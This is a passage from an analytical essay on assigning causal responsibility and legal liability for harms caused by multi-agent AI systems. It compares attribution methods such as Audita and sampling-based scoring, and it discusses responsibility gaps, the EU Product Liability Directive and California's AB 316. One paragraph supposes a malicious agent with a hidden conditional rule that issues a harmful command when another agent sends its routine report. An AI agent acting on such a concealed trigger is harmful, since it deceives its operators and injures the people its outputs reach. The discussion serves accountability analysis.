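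In simulated accidents with two redundant commands, Audita gave exactly the right degrees, while a method that removed one command at a time gave both commands 0. The right degrees came from the same kind of definition that Audita uses, so this result mainly shows that the program computes what it is meant to compute.

The mathematics problems are a harder test. Du and Chen measure error by adding up the differences between the reported and correct degrees:

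| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Correct one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita, causation only | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, causation and duties | 0.170 |

The full system did best, but its causal part alone did no better than correcting one step at a time. The improvement came from checking whether each agent had broken a rule. The correct answers also took those rules into account, so a method that ignored them was at a disadvantage.

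The computing time doubles with each additional candidate message, and in Du and Chen's tests Audita could handle at most about eight candidates in one second.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the full search with random sampling. Their method needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened. It repeatedly draws a random group of suspects, changes them all while holding some other variables fixed, and records whether the outcome changes. They prove that, under certain conditions, every cause under the modified definition gets a positive score.

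To test it, they chained together copies of the story of Suzy and Billy. With four copies, an exact search has to consider 65,025 combinations of variables to change and freeze, and it reached its one-hour limit at 17 variables. Sampling handled between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings, and the versions that froze variables stayed above 85 per cent accuracy up to at least 73. But exactly one of the two throwers was responsible in each copy, so the program only had to choose between them. The result is therefore little evidence about symmetric cases, in which choosing only one would be a mistake.

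Suppose the sampling is applied to three voters and draws groups of one, two or three equally often. Of the draws that include a given voter, one sixth contain nobody else, and the outcome changes in the other five sixths, so each voter scores 5/6. Now suppose a fourth agent that only formats the answer joins them, and groups can have up to four members. The voters still score 5/6, but the formatter scores 7/10, because it is often drawn together with at least two voters. A high score alone therefore does not prove that an agent was involved. In another of their tests, Urbaniak and colleagues subtract the score of a variable they know to be irrelevant, and a similar correction would be needed here.

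| Method | What it gives for the three voters | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No decisive error | One rerun per mistake |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | 1/3 each | Doubles with each agent |
| Sarmiento and colleagues | Three overdetermining pairs | Square of the number of events, for pairs |
| Du and Chen | 1/2 each | Doubles with each candidate |
| Urbaniak and colleagues | 5/6 each, before any correction | Number of samples, which the user chooses |

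### Logs and reruns

Finding joint causes requires either a good model of the system or the ability to run it again, not just an ordinary log. When Du and Chen applied a reduced version of Audita to the fixed logs of Who&When, it identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than all three methods that simply asked a language model.

An exact rerun requires the same model weights, tools and random choices. Many companies use models that another company hosts and may change or withdraw. If they can't rerun a failure exactly, they can only estimate how much a correction lowers the chance of failure by repeating the run many times. Outsiders without access to the model, as with the intrusion into Hugging Face, cannot make even this estimate.

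The log must also cover every channel through which agents influence one another. In a simulation, Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination to a channel that Audita did not record. Audita then missed some of the responsibility but did not shift any to the wrong agents.

Someone who equates causation with guilt can blame the wrong agent even with a complete log. Suppose a malicious agent adopts the rule "if agent B sends its usual report, give the harmful command, and otherwise behave". Agent B sends its report as instructed. The harm would not have happened without the report, so B is a but-for cause, and an accurate rerun without the report will confirm this. Du and Chen created 600 similar incidents. Audita correctly classified the innocent agent as a cause in all of them but never as culpable, because it had broken no rule.

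They see a legal need for such records because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events. They describe this requirement as already in force, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Who answers for the harm

A developer can retrain an agent or switch it off, but an agent has no money to pay a victim, and it's doubtful that switching it off punishes it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from the question of who authorised that agent to act. Only the answer to the second question identifies somebody who can pay the victim.

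Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm caused by a machine that learns. Its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish four such gaps. For example, there may be nobody who deserves blame, or nobody who can explain a decision to the public. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that the technology creates such a gap, arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are more varied and flexible than Matthias's argument assumes.

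Matthias's argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. An operator who could not have foreseen a particular mistake may not deserve blame for it, but still chose to use, and profited from, a system that makes unforeseeable mistakes. We can make that operator pay compensation without blaming anyone.

Redundancy also makes it difficult to attribute a harm to any one agent. Suppose a company combines three agents from three developers into a product that checks drug doses by majority vote. A hospital uses it, all three agents approve a dose that is ten times too high, and a patient is injured. Each developer can point out that the other two agents would still have approved the dose. The company that combined them cannot say this, because the hospital would not have given the dose without the product's approval.

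If only the developers are liable, the patient can't recover anything until she overcomes the problem that no single agent's vote was necessary. Developers can improve their own agents, but may not know which other agents will vote alongside them. If only the hospital is liable, she doesn't need a verdict on each agent, and the hospital has a reason to choose its tools carefully. But it can't repair the models, and may have been unable to discover that all three share a weakness. If everyone is jointly liable, as in the bus case, she can recover in full and the defendants have to divide the bill. This is the best arrangement for the patient, but it is harsher on a small developer, which may have to pay the others' shares even though its agent cast one unnecessary vote.

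The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes close to the third arrangement for makers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and several liable companies are jointly and severally liable. The directive does not generally make a hospital liable just for using a product. It covers injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a share-price collapse. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, which cover products placed on the market after that date, so courts will also be applying the old rules to older products for years.

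The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A court must presume that a defect caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. It can also presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut both presumptions. These rules help a patient who can't find out what happened inside the software. They help less when everyone knows what happened and disagrees only about whether a contribution that wasn't needed for the harm is a cause, because the directive does not define causation.

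The choice of causal test hardly matters for the company that sold the combined product, but it matters for the three developers, because the maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. Any two of the three agents would have been enough to make the product defective, so none of the developers is liable under the but-for test, while all of them are under the NESS test.

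| Who is sued | What the patient must establish | Verdict on each agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, if it answers for its tools | The system caused the injury | No |
| The company that combined the agents | The product was defective and caused the injury | No |
| One of the three developers | Its agent made the product defective | Yes |
| All of them jointly | Each defendant's contribution was a cause | Yes for the developers, but not to fix the sum she recovers |

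California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This closes one version of the responsibility gap in court but leaves other defences about causation available. A developer sued in California over the drug dose could not argue that its agent acted by itself, but it could argue that the patient would have received the same dose even if its agent had voted the other way.
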